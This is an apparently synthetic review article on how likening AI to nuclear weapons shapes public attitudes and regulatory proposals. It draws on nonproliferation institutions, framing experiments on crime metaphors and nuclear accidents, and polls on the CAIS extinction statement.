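# Comparing AI to nuclear weapons: effects on public attitudes and on the design of regulation

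## What the nuclear comparison is and what it includes

A nuclear comparison is any statement that likens artificial intelligence (AI), its risks or its governance to nuclear weapons, nuclear power or their history. Politicians, technology executives and researchers often make such comparisons. In February 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the race to build advanced AI "Manhattan Project 2", after the wartime American programme that produced the first atomic bombs. A year later Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a summit in Delhi that the world might need an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civilian nuclear sites.

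More comparisons followed in September 2026, around the yearly gathering of world leaders at the United Nations (UN). Ivonne A-Baki, a diplomat and Tonga's nominee for UN Secretary-General, urged governments to regulate AI as they regulate nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons, cited nuclear weapons as proof that governments can manage a global risk. Maness (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, a column for the conservative American site Townhall, drew on the history of nuclear weapons for ways to keep humans accountable for AI.

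Analysts have compared AI to at least fifty things other than nuclear weapons, including electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that the nuclear comparison has become the dominant one. But Wright, Altman and A-Baki made quite different claims, and accepting one does not require accepting the others.

### Severity, institutions and rivalry

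A severity comparison is a claim about how bad the harm could be. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by Manhattan Project veterans in 1945, keeps a symbolic Doomsday Clock on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. In the *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026), its board set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, closer than ever before. The board's list of dangers included nuclear war, climate change, the misuse of biotechnology, "the potential threat of artificial intelligence ...". The board called the AI threat only "potential", and the phrase doesn't specify how AI might do the damage or who should prevent it. Elon Musk went further and rated AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons, a remark cited in Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024). The most quoted severity comparison is a one-sentence statement of May 2023, in which AI scientists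 and executives placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

An institutional comparison is about how to govern. Altman's words in Delhi, as the Independent on Saturday's *OpenAI's Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation* (2026) gives them, were that the world "may need something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI". He wanted it to be able to react quickly as circumstances change. Nobody has to believe that AI could kill on the scale of a nuclear war to agree with him. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made an institutional comparison in November 2026 that had no bomb in it at all. Speaking to the Security Council, he put nuclear energy with aviation and medicine among the technologies people trust most, and he credited that trust to governments' having held the makers to account, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to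 set up guardrails for AI* (2026) records. (Nuclear energy is an odd choice for that list, given how far public support for it fell in many countries after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.)

Race comparisons focus on rivalry. Wright's "Manhattan Project 2", a short example, recommends that the state quickly put money and talent into the problem because a rival may get there first. Others use the same history as a warning, since the Manhattan Project led to an arms race that left both superpowers able to destroy each other. Wright's race comparison and Altman's institutional comparison support opposing approaches. People who want a new Manhattan Project want to acquire a capability before others do, while those who look to the IAEA mostly want outsiders to be able to check what everyone is doing.

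In practice, speakers combine these claims. A-Baki made all of them within a few paragraphs of a long interview published in a Lithuanian newspaper (Lrytas, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves*, 2026). She said that the world was close to a third world war, which would be more dangerous because AI would threaten people alongside nuclear weapons (severity). She wanted the same kind of regulation for both (institutions), and she said that Presidents Trump and Xi should cooperate on AI instead of competing (rivalry). If a reader came away from the interview more worried, or more supportive of a UN agency, we could not tell which of the claims had caused the change.

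Some statements mention AI and nuclear weapons together without comparing them. In the same November speech, Guterres called the possible integration of AI into nuclear command systems a recipe for catastrophe, a worry about what AI might do to the control of real warheads. The ATOMIC Act, a bill that US representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs introduced in 2026, does not depend on the comparison either, despite its name. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) explains that the bill would have Department of Energy laboratories test the largest AI models for nuclear dangers before their release, including the chance that a model helps somebody build a weapon.

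### What the treaty and the two agencies do

Three names from the nuclear world keep coming up in the AI debate, and they belong to quite different things.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is central to nonproliferation, meaning policy to stop a dangerous capability from spreading to more states or groups. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Five members (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states because they tested a device before 1967, and they promise not to help anyone else get one. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and every member undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty has no inspectors of its own. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003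 that it was leaving.

The inspectors come from the IAEA, which is older than the treaty. President Eisenhower proposed it in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in 1953, and it was founded in 1957. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, writes that Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology and keep weapons from spreading, but also to make a risky technology respectable and draw the public's attention away from its military side. The agency still helps countries use nuclear technology. It also still runs safeguards, which are the declarations, accounting and inspections it uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The NPT requires members without nuclear weapons to accept these checks.

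News reports tend to call the IAEA the "UN nuclear watchdog", as does Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026), a UN News report on the opening of the agency's seventieth General Conference. The label can suggest more power than the agency has. The IAEA cannot close a plant or punish a government. Its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. It does not control the arsenals of the nuclear-weapon states, and its safety standards are advice that national regulators may adopt.

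The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a national regulator of that kind. It opened in 1975, after Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The NRC regulates mainly through licensing, which forbids an activity until a regulator approves it. No company may build or run a commercial reactor in the United States without the commission's permission. The NRC also oversees fuel plants and the use of radioactive material in hospitals and industry. It has no authority over nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy designs and maintains the warheads, the military deploys them, and only the president can order their use.

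So different bodies regulate nuclear weapons and power plants, under different rules. A speaker who calls AI as dangerous as nuclear weapons and then asks for an "NRC for AI" is proposing a power plant regulator as the model for controlling a weapons-like danger. Licensing may still suit AI for other reasons, but the record of nuclear weapons control would not be evidence for it. "An IAEA for AI" has a similar gap. Where the IAEA succeeds, it does so by monitoring civilian programmes in countries that have already agreed to give up nuclear weapons, and nobody has yet asked the leading AI powers to give up anything comparable.

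### Who has made the comparison since 2023

The present wave of nuclear comparisons began a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Altman testified to the US Senate in May 2023 and, as Röhrlich recounts, cited the creation of the IAEA as a precedent for regulating a technology. Within a week, he and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote on OpenAI's website that the most powerful future systems would probably need something like an IAEA, with authority to inspect them, require audits and restrict their use. Guterres supported an IAEA-like body that June. According to Klyman and Piliero, Altman has also suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, which is a very different proposal from an international inspectorate. His moves between the two proposals have drawn little comment.

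*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), a podcast on nuclear policy, discusses why AI's leading figures like this comparison so much. One possible answer comes from Röhrlich's history of the IAEA, in which governments that offered to write the rules were also claiming leadership of the field. A company head who proposes a regulator for his own industry may be doing something similar, though motives are hard to prove and the proposal could be right whatever the motive. Altman's Delhi speech can be read either way. In it, he asked for an international body and also warned against concentrating power, and Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that he wanted AI to spread widely to avoid dangerous centralisation. Eisenhower's agency, which had to both spread a technology and police it, is a natural model for someone who wants both.

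Governments have been more selective about which parts of the comparison they accept. The United States is a clear example, since it accepts the comparison to a nuclear race but rejects the comparison to nuclear institutions. Its Energy Secretary made the Manhattan Project comparison in 2025. The Delhi summit shifted the international agenda from AI safety towards adoption and development, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), and Washington endorsed the summit's declaration while opposing formal global structures for governing AI. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Slashdot, *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI*, 2026). He also promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence'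 at the UN*, 2026).

The UN has so far set up a scientific panel, meant to give all countries the same evidence, and a Global Dialogue in which every country has a voice. Neither carries out inspections, as the IAEA does. In November 2026 Guterres was still asking for common ways to verify risks and for "credible and independent oversight". Three years earlier, he had hoped an IAEA-style agency would provide roughly the same things.

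### Why the choice of nuclear example matters

Critics of the comparison mostly point to differences between the technologies. Klyman and Piliero acknowledge that both can cause catastrophe, have peaceful and violent uses, and emerged amid competition between great powers. They also note that both depend on scarce physical inputs, enriched uranium or plutonium for nuclear weapons and advanced chips for AI. But they point out that AI is general-purpose, that private firms lead its development, that models are often free to download, and that AI had not caused mass deaths when they wrote in 2024. They recommend borrowing more from fields such as cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons.

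A less common criticism is that the nuclear comparison uses the wrong example. In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, February 2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war. Nuclear winter is the prospect, which scientists first worked out in the early 1980s, that smoke from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight for years. Temperatures would fall, harvests would fail, and people would starve in countries that no missile had hit.

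Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack object that likening AI to a sudden thermonuclear attack relies on an early Cold War picture of nuclear danger and ignores what experts learned later. They would instead compare AI to a disturbance of global systems, whose effects cascade in ways that are uncertain and hard to trace. They say such effects have already begun, citing disinformation that breeds distrust, social media algorithms that increase polarisation, and synthetic media that weaken a shared sense of reality. They also warn that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the "all-or-nothing thinking" behind some of the worst dynamics of the arms race.

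The two pictures suggest different jobs for a regulator. If the danger is like a nuclear attack, it comes at a single moment that a few people control, so the sensible policy is to guard that moment. If it is like a nuclear winter, harm builds up through systems that nobody is in charge of, and there is more to gain from monitoring, research and making societies harder to disrupt. The winter analogy also has a weakness, because a nuclear winter needs a nuclear war to set it off, whereas disinformation and polarisation have no such trigger. It is not the milder picture either, since in some models of a large war famine kills more people than the explosions do.

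Other examples from nuclear history suggest different policies. Klyman and Piliero pick permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a warhead without authority. They write that the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union because it was safer if its rival had it too, and Jason Matheny, a former US deputy national security adviser, has called for an equivalent for AI. Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy but finds one useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a leading AI company can make a similarly solitary decision to release a model. In both cases, she writes, politicians and the public have grown uneasy about one person having so much power. Her example supports domestic checks on executives, which are very different from the IAEA's work.

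### Two questions and the ways to test them

The nuclear comparison raises two questions. The first is whether it changes how risky people think AI is, whom they trust to control it, and which institutions they prefer. The second is whether it pushes policy towards licensing and nonproliferation schemes that suit AI poorly.

Social scientists know how to test whether the nuclear comparison changes public attitudes. They look for a framing effect, a change in opinion that comes from which aspect of a subject a message stresses. Likening AI to a warhead stresses catastrophe and secrecy, while likening it to a power station stresses inspections and electricity. An ordinary poll cannot isolate a framing effect, because people who compare AI to nuclear weapons and also fear it more may have feared it before they made the comparison.

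A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly giving respondents different texts and then asking everyone the same questions. Suppose 1,000 people read a paragraph with a nuclear comparison and another 1,000 read the same paragraph without it, and 60% of the first group and 50% of the second then favour a new regulator. Because people were assigned at random, the groups should differ only by chance and in the text they read. With groups of this size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points, so the researchers could attribute most of the ten-point gap to the comparison.

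In a conjoint experiment, survey respondents choose between two packages, such as two proposed AI regulators, whose features vary at random. A regulator might be national or international, might or might not send inspectors, and might approve models before release or only punish harm afterwards. Over thousands of choices, researchers can work out how much each feature matters by comparing how often people pick packages with it and without it. They can learn this way that people like inspections, but not whether people like them because of something they have heard about nuclear weapons, unless they also vary what respondents read beforehand.

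Experiments of this sort cannot settle the question about policy, which requires two other kinds of evidence. The first is the record of what officials proposed and enacted, and why. A bill's resemblance to nuclear licensing is not enough to show influence, because a bill that requires approval before release resembles the rules for new medicines or aircraft just as much. The second is an assessment of how well the nuclear schemes suit AI, which does not depend on where legislators got the idea.

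## How comparisons change judgement: theory and experiments outside AI

Psychologists and political scientists began studying how analogies affect judgement decades before anyone proposed an IAEA for AI. Their experiments concern crime, foreign wars and nuclear power stations, so they cannot show how comparing AI to nuclear weapons affects opinions about AI. But they show how the comparison could change opinions, and roughly by how much if its effect is similar to those already measured.

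### From a resemblance to a remedy

In *Analogies at War* (1992), a book on how American officials reasoned about Vietnam, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong reduced analogy to a formula. If two events share a characteristic X, and the older one also had characteristic Y, we infer that the newer one will have Y too. *Chernobyl. Fukushima. Indian Point?* (Boscarino, 2016) uses this formula to explain why analogies persuade.

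The nuclear comparison fits the formula. Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian and military uses (X), and international inspectors monitor civilian nuclear technology (Y), so international inspectors could monitor AI too. The inference is only as strong as the link between X and Y, which is weak here. Inspectors can monitor nuclear sites because enriched uranium and plutonium are scarce and emit radiation that instruments can detect, not because the technology has two uses. Steel also has civilian and military uses, but no agency tracks every tonne of it.

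Listeners rarely take an analogy apart like this. Someone who has just heard AI compared to nuclear weapons will probably think of catastrophe, secrecy and rival states rather than spam filters or medical scans. They then fill gaps in their knowledge of AI with what they know about the bomb, and may assume, for instance, that only a few governments could ever build AI. They also transfer their feelings about the bomb to AI. Because the bomb already has familiar remedies (treaties, inspectors, export controls, deterrence), these seem like common sense for AI too, even before anyone has argued for them.

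Even a trivial resemblance to a past event can change people's judgement. In a 1981 experiment that Boscarino describes, the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked students how the United States should respond when a totalitarian state threatened a small democracy. Some read a version with incidental details that recalled the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars, and others read one with details that recalled Vietnam, such as refugees fleeing in small boats. Students who read the Second World War version were more inclined to intervene.

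### Dread, and numbness to large numbers

In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Paul Slovic studied why the public and experts disagree about risk. He and his colleagues had people rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles and caffeine to nerve gas, on qualities such as how new they were and how much control people had over their exposure. The ratings fell into two clusters, which Slovic's 1987 article in *Science* called dread risk and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread risk if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and unfair in whom it harms. It scores high on unknown risk if people cannot observe it, its effects are delayed, or it is new to them or to science.

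Reactor accidents, radioactive waste and fallout score high on both the dread and unknown scales. Nobody can see or smell radiation, the cancers it causes may take decades to appear, and one accident can contaminate a region whose residents never agreed to the risk. Nuclear war is at the extreme end of the dread scale but lower on the unknown scale, presumably because people know what a bomb does. Poortinga (2014), in *Nuclear Accidents and Public Opinion*, says nuclear power has a bad reputation partly because people associate it with nuclear weapons. If that is right, dread of the bomb spread to a related technology long before people began comparing the bomb with AI.

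In Slovic's data, the more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted it regulated, while experts' judgements of risk followed the expected number of deaths. These are correlations across hazards, so they don't prove that increasing dread makes people want stricter regulation. They are still the main reason to expect that comparing AI to nuclear weapons would make people judge it riskier and want stricter regulation. AI is new and hard to observe, so it would probably score high on unknown risk even without the comparison, which would mostly add dread.

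People seem to judge risks partly by how they feel about them, a shortcut that psychologists call the affect heuristic. But feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of deaths. The deaths of a hundred thousand strangers don't feel a thousand times worse than the deaths of a hundred, a loss of sensitivity known as psychic numbing.

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2026), Slovic and colleagues gave 2,957 American adults a mock news story about a ground war with Iran that the United States would eventually win. Most versions of the story forecast between 100 and 40,000 American deaths, and one gave no figure. Participants chose between fighting on and launching a nuclear strike to hasten the end of the war. For about half of them the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and for the rest it would kill 2 million. Support differed little between the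 two, at 31.6% for the smaller strike and 27.6% for the larger. The forecast of American deaths had a much larger effect, with support for the smaller strike rising from 13.8% when the story gave no forecast to 50% when it forecast 40,000 deaths.

The researchers then offered everyone both strikes. Among people who had first seen only the 2-million-death strike, support for at least one nuclear strike rose from 27.6% to 40.0%, because many who had rejected that strike accepted the smaller one when it was offered alongside. One of them called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". Answering a second time may have led some people to reconsider, but that can't explain much of the rise, since support barely changed (31.6% to 32.2%) in the group that had first seen the smaller strike.

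This study is about the use of nuclear weapons and did not involve comparing them with another technology. But it casts some doubt on the expectation that comparing AI to a more severe danger must raise alarm. If people judge a danger by what it is compared with, AI could look worse beside nuclear war because the two seem to belong in the same category, or it could look milder, as the smaller strike did beside the larger one. Psychic numbing also suggests that a phrase like "as dangerous as nuclear war" affects people because they picture a mushroom cloud, and that adding estimates of the death toll would change little.

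### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on whether a comparison changes the remedy people prefer are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in its neighbourhoods, and half that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing its neighbourhoods. Both versions gave the same crime figures and were followed by a question about what the city should do. Among students who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or tougher sentences, against 56% of those who read about a virus. Most of the others proposed social reform, such as better schools or help for the poor.

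These answers matched what a separate group of 28 people had said a city should do about real beasts and viruses. That group had said it should hunt down a wild animal and cage or kill it, but trace the source of a virus and stop it spreading. Hardly any of the students, only 15, named the metaphor as an influence on their answer. Most pointed to the statistics.

In follow-up experiments in the same paper, changing a single word, so that crime was either "a beast" or "a virus", still produced a gap of 71% to 54%. When people only supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor, the gap disappeared (64% to 65%), so the word had an effect only when it was applied to crime. Timing may matter too. A metaphor in the opening sentence influenced which information readers wanted to look up next, but the same metaphor in the last sentence did not. Thibodeau and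 Boroditsky concluded that readers fit later facts into a metaphor they have already met. If so, a speech about AI that opens with Hiroshima should have more effect than one that ends with it. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the same two researchers found an effect even among people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, objected that the original studies had not compared the two metaphors with a neutral description of crime, or recorded people's views before they read, so it was unclear which metaphor was changing people's opinions, or what those opinions had been to begin with. They also noticed that the one-word version contained other phrases that suit an animal attack or an illness, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". They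 added a text that called crime "a problem" and made versions without the supporting phrases. They then ran four experiments, the first in Dutch and the others in English, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people. Participants ranked five policies, and the researchers scored each person from 0 (both top choices were reforms) to 2 (both were enforcement).

None of the four experiments showed an effect of metaphor. In the largest, the average score was 1.05 when the text described crime as a beast, 1.09 as a virus and 1.10 as simply a problem. Reading about crime did change people's minds, whichever text they read. In the two experiments that measured opinion before and after reading, the average score rose from 1.16 to 1.44 and from 0.75 to 1.15.

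Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, had changed its meaning. People had earlier rated it 59 on a 100-point scale, slightly on the enforcement side, but by 2014 the rating had fallen to 37, on the reform side. They reclassified the policy and combined the largest of the Steen experiments with a new one of their own. After this change, 34.0% of people who read about a beast chose enforcement, against 29.6% of those who read about a virus. Under the old classification, the difference in the combined data had run the other way. They also ran a test without the disputed policy, in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and better education. In that test, 61.0% of those who read about a beast chose patrols, against 53.4% of those who read about a virus.

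A German replication is no more decisive. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 people and found the expected difference, but it was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which makes significance easier to reach by looking for a difference only in the predicted direction. The difference was no longer significant when they included mixed answers, as the original study had.

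The metaphor's effect shrank from the original 18 points to between four and eight in the later tests. The four-point figure depends on a reclassification made after the first analysis had failed, and the eight-point figure was only just statistically significant. In the test with two options, 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap almost three times as large as the metaphor's. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky had reported that a metaphor could divide people more than party did.

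Crime may be a poor subject for finding such effects, since most people already have opinions about it. Steen and colleagues suggest that a metaphor may matter only when readers need it to understand the subject. If so, a nuclear comparison could influence opinions about AI more than the beast metaphor influenced opinions about crime, because fewer people have a settled view of AI. In *The Psychology of Framing*, a review that Thibodeau co-wrote, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) ask why some messages are so potent and others so ineffectual, a question the crime experiments don't answer.

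### Reminding people of Chernobyl

The closest older test of a nuclear analogy concerns nuclear power. In April 2011, weeks after the accident at the Fukushima plant in Japan, Greenpeace hung a banner in New York's Grand Central Station that read "Chernobyl. Fukushima. Indian Point?" Indian Point was a nuclear plant north of the city. Jessica Boscarino tested whether linking accidents in this way turns people against nuclear power. She expected it to, because people can blame a single accident on a bad site or a careless operator, while a series of accidents suggests that the technology is to blame.

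In 2015, the Marist Poll ran a survey experiment with 2,544 American adults. One group answered questions about nuclear power without any introduction. A second group first heard a short account of Fukushima, followed by the opposing views that it illustrated the dangers of nuclear power and that nuclear power was still a reliable domestic source of energy. A third group heard the same account with a phrase likening Fukushima to Chernobyl, and a fourth heard it with a phrase likening Fukushima to Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident in Pennsylvania.

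Overall, the reminders changed neither how safe people thought nuclear power was nor whether they supported it, regardless of which accident they heard about. Boscarino had wrongly predicted that Three Mile Island would have more effect because it happened in the United States, and that older people would react more strongly because they remembered both accidents. People who heard an introduction were somewhat less likely to answer "unsure".

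Republicans reacted in the opposite way to what Boscarino had predicted. Among those who heard about accidents, 75.1% called nuclear power safe, against 64.5% of those who heard nothing, and 49.1% strongly supported it, against 34.7%. Opinion among Democrats and independents did not change significantly. The only group that became warier was people living within 50 miles of a plant, where 28.2% of those who heard an introduction wanted more nuclear power, against 34.4% of those who didn't. Boscarino attributes the Republicans' reaction to motivated reasoning, the habit of defending a view one already holds against unwelcome evidence. A British study, *Reconciling nuclear risk*, found something similar after Fukushima, when supporters of nuclear power kept their position by stressing how much the country needed it.

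The Republican figures combine everyone who heard any introduction, including people who heard about Fukushima alone, and compare them with people who heard nothing. Republicans may therefore have responded to the analogy, to the mention of an accident, or to the reminder that nuclear power is a reliable domestic source of energy. Boscarino also examined several other groups, and checking more groups makes it more likely that one will show a difference by chance. Still, the gap in strong support is large enough that chance alone would rarely produce it.

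Her study also covers only one technology. Fukushima and Chernobyl were both reactor accidents, so the comparison is easy to grasp, and by 2015 Americans had been arguing about nuclear power for decades. AI and nuclear weapons are less alike, and opinions about AI are newer. These differences could make people easier to persuade, or make the comparison easier to dismiss.

### How officials and lawmakers use analogies

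Policymakers have more time and information than survey respondents, but Khong thinks they rely on analogies too. By his account, an official facing an unfamiliar problem uses a historical case to judge what kind of situation it is, what is at stake, what the options are, how likely each option is to work, whether it is morally right, and what the dangers are.

In 1965, as the Johnson administration debated sending troops to Vietnam, officials drew mainly on two historical cases, and both inclined them towards intervention. One was Munich, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, and which officials remembered as proof that concessions invite aggression. The other was Korea, where American troops had held back a communist invasion. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued against intervention by citing France's defeat by Vietnamese forces at Dien Bien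 Phu in 1954, but he did not persuade the administration.

Khong's questions help explain why the Manhattan Project and the IAEA suggest such different AI policies. Each comparison implies a full set of answers, including what the main danger is: delay for the Manhattan Project, and a country that cheats for the IAEA. An official can reach these answers without using any facts about AI.

Scholars disagree about whether analogies guide leaders' decisions or only justify them afterwards. Public speeches cannot settle the matter, because leaders have reasons to pick flattering history, as George W. Bush did when he likened the attacks of September 2001 to Pearl Harbor. Khong tried to avoid this problem by using declassified records of what officials told each other in private. A speech that mentions Oppenheimer shows only what the speaker expected an audience to like, so a similar test for AI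 would need minutes and memos from before a decision.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas follows metaphors further into the machinery of policy. In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, he identifies five stages at which they can shape what happens to a technology:

- **Invention.** Soviet ideologues in the early 1950s attacked cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Soviet researchers came to treat computers as tools to think with, not as machines that might think.
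- **Research on the technology's effects.** Comparing software code with legal texts, for example, drew lawyers into studying code.
- **The political agenda.** Vivid accounts of injuries helped campaigners win bans on blinding lasers and landmines, though a similar approach has done less against "killer robots".
- **Debate over policy.** Early arguments about nanotechnology leaned heavily on comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified crops.
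- **Legislation and court cases.** Artists suing the makers of image generators have called them collage tools, which implies copying, while defenders prefer to liken them to an inspector who measures paintings.

Maas lists 55 analogies for AI and puts nuclear weapons under "critical strategic asset", a category that presents AI more as a race than as a danger. He argues that proposals to copy the IAEA give policymakers and the public hidden assumptions about which of AI's problems need a global response, whether that response needs a new organisation, and whether governments could realistically create one. This is plausible, but most of his evidence is historical, so it can't show how the nanotechnology debate would have gone without the comparison to asbestos. He is also cautious about the crime experiments, noting that most people favoured law and order even after reading a description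 of crime as a virus.

### Four predictions for AI

People who read a text comparing the severity of AI's dangers to that of nuclear weapons should rate the possible harm from AI as greater than people who read the same text without the comparison. Slovic's work on dread supports this prediction, but psychic numbing could weaken the effect, and AI might look mild beside nuclear war. A fair test needs a third text that compares AI to another grave danger, such as a pandemic. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of reading about mass death for the effect of the nuclear comparison. In the Steen experiments, similarly, reading about crime shifted people's views regardless of the metaphor.

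*A shift towards prior approval and international control.* An institutional comparison should make people more willing to require a regulator's permission before a company releases an AI system, and to give an international body power over it. Researchers should measure these preferences separately, because a national regulator licenses power plants and an international agency inspects them. They should also check beforehand how people understand each option, since participants may interpret it differently from the researchers, as happened with neighbourhood watch. If readers became more worried but wanted the same rules as before, that would be evidence against the idea that an analogy changes which remedies people favour.

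A race comparison should raise support for public spending on AI and lower support for pausing AI or sharing it. The Iran study gives some reason to expect this, since people accepted far more drastic measures when their own side's lives were at risk. A speech that mentions both the Manhattan Project and the IAEA could push its audience in opposite directions and leave average support unchanged, so an experiment needs a separate text for each comparison.

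Some people, probably those who already like AI, can be expected to find the comparison exaggerated, trust the speaker less, and perhaps end up less worried than before. This prediction is based on Boscarino's results for Republicans. To detect this effect, researchers would have to record people's views of AI well before the experiment and say in advance which groups they expect to resist the comparison.

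Each of the four tests would need roughly 1,600 people per text to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of five percentage points, assuming that the effects are about as large as those in the later crime studies and that opinion is split almost evenly. The Steen team's largest experiment had fewer than 200.

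## Surveys that ask people to rank AI beside nuclear war

The most quoted comparison of the severity of AI and nuclear risks is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published in May 2023. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

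Pollsters have since asked American adults, Germans, South Koreans, Harvard undergraduates and the audience at a book talk whether they agree or disagree with the sentence the signatories endorsed.

### What Americans said in 2023

Rethink Priorities (2023), a think tank that advises charities and funders, showed the statement to 2,407 American adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, within days of its publication. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and adjusted the results to match the population by age, education, party and other traits. It estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. When it asked whether people supported or opposed the statement, 58% supported it and 22% opposed it.

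The same people sounded calmer on other questions. When asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, half said 15% or less, and the most common answer was about 1%. About 68% worried only a little or not at all about AI's effects on their daily lives. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agree with the statement may not support policies that would give AI as much priority as pandemics or nuclear weapons, and that people may support such policies without thinking the dangers comparable.

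Later polling supports the first half of that warning. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Respondents can agree that something should be a "global priority" without giving up any other issue, whereas choosing two issues means leaving out all the others.

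### Why some people disagreed

Rethink Priorities then recruited another 1,101 Americans, showed them the sentence and asked them to explain their answers in their own words. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed by theme, with some explanations counted under more than one. Of those 342 people, 36% said other priorities mattered more, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said AI was not yet a threat. Another argument, that humans would stay in control of AI, came from 8.8%. The same share pointed to AI's benefits, and 2.9% dismissed the worry as science fiction.

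Many of those with other priorities objected to the comparison. One thought it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war", and another wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Some accepted that AI might become dangerous but thought a nuclear war could happen sooner. Others brought up climate change, which the sentence does not mention. Among those who disagreed, 43.3% of the younger half said other priorities mattered more, compared with 27.8% of the older half, and climate change may help explain the gap.

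The researchers cautioned that their data do not show that the nuclear comparison makes anyone less concerned about AI, since a person can deny that AI is as bad as nuclear war and still think it is very bad. They did raise the possibility that the comparison backfires, and suggested that people might resent it because they care a lot about the other dangers, or might find it hard to believe.

Respondents also seem to have read "alongside" in different ways. Some took it to mean that AI matters as much as nuclear war. Others may have taken it to mean only that AI belongs in the same broad class of danger, or on a long list of things governments should work on. "AI is nothing compared to a war" is a good objection to the claim of equal importance, but not to the weaker claims.

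The researchers analysed only the comments of people who disagreed, so there is no estimate of how many people the mention of nuclear war persuaded to agree. Those comments allow a rough guess at how many it could have put off. The 36% who named other priorities come to about 123 people, or 11% of everyone who took the survey. Even if all of them would have agreed to a sentence that left out nuclear war, agreement would have risen by only about 11 percentage points. The real figure is probably well below that, given how many wrote about climate change.

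One respondent disagreed with the statement because AI could improve daily life, but added that it "does need to be controlled, like nuclear weapons". The respondent would not endorse the best-known comparison of how severe the two dangers are, but volunteered a comparison of how they should be controlled.

### The same sentence in front of other audiences

In July 2023 the pollster YouGov put the CAIS sentence to 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, and 70% agreed. Rethink Priorities had found 11 points less support about a month earlier with the same wording. It surveyed all adults rather than just voters, which may account for part of the gap. The AI Policy Institute's poll also asked about catastrophic accidents and trust in technology executives, which could have made people warier if those questions came first.

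Agreement was lower in a UK government survey of several countries, ranging from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea. Among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% agreed.

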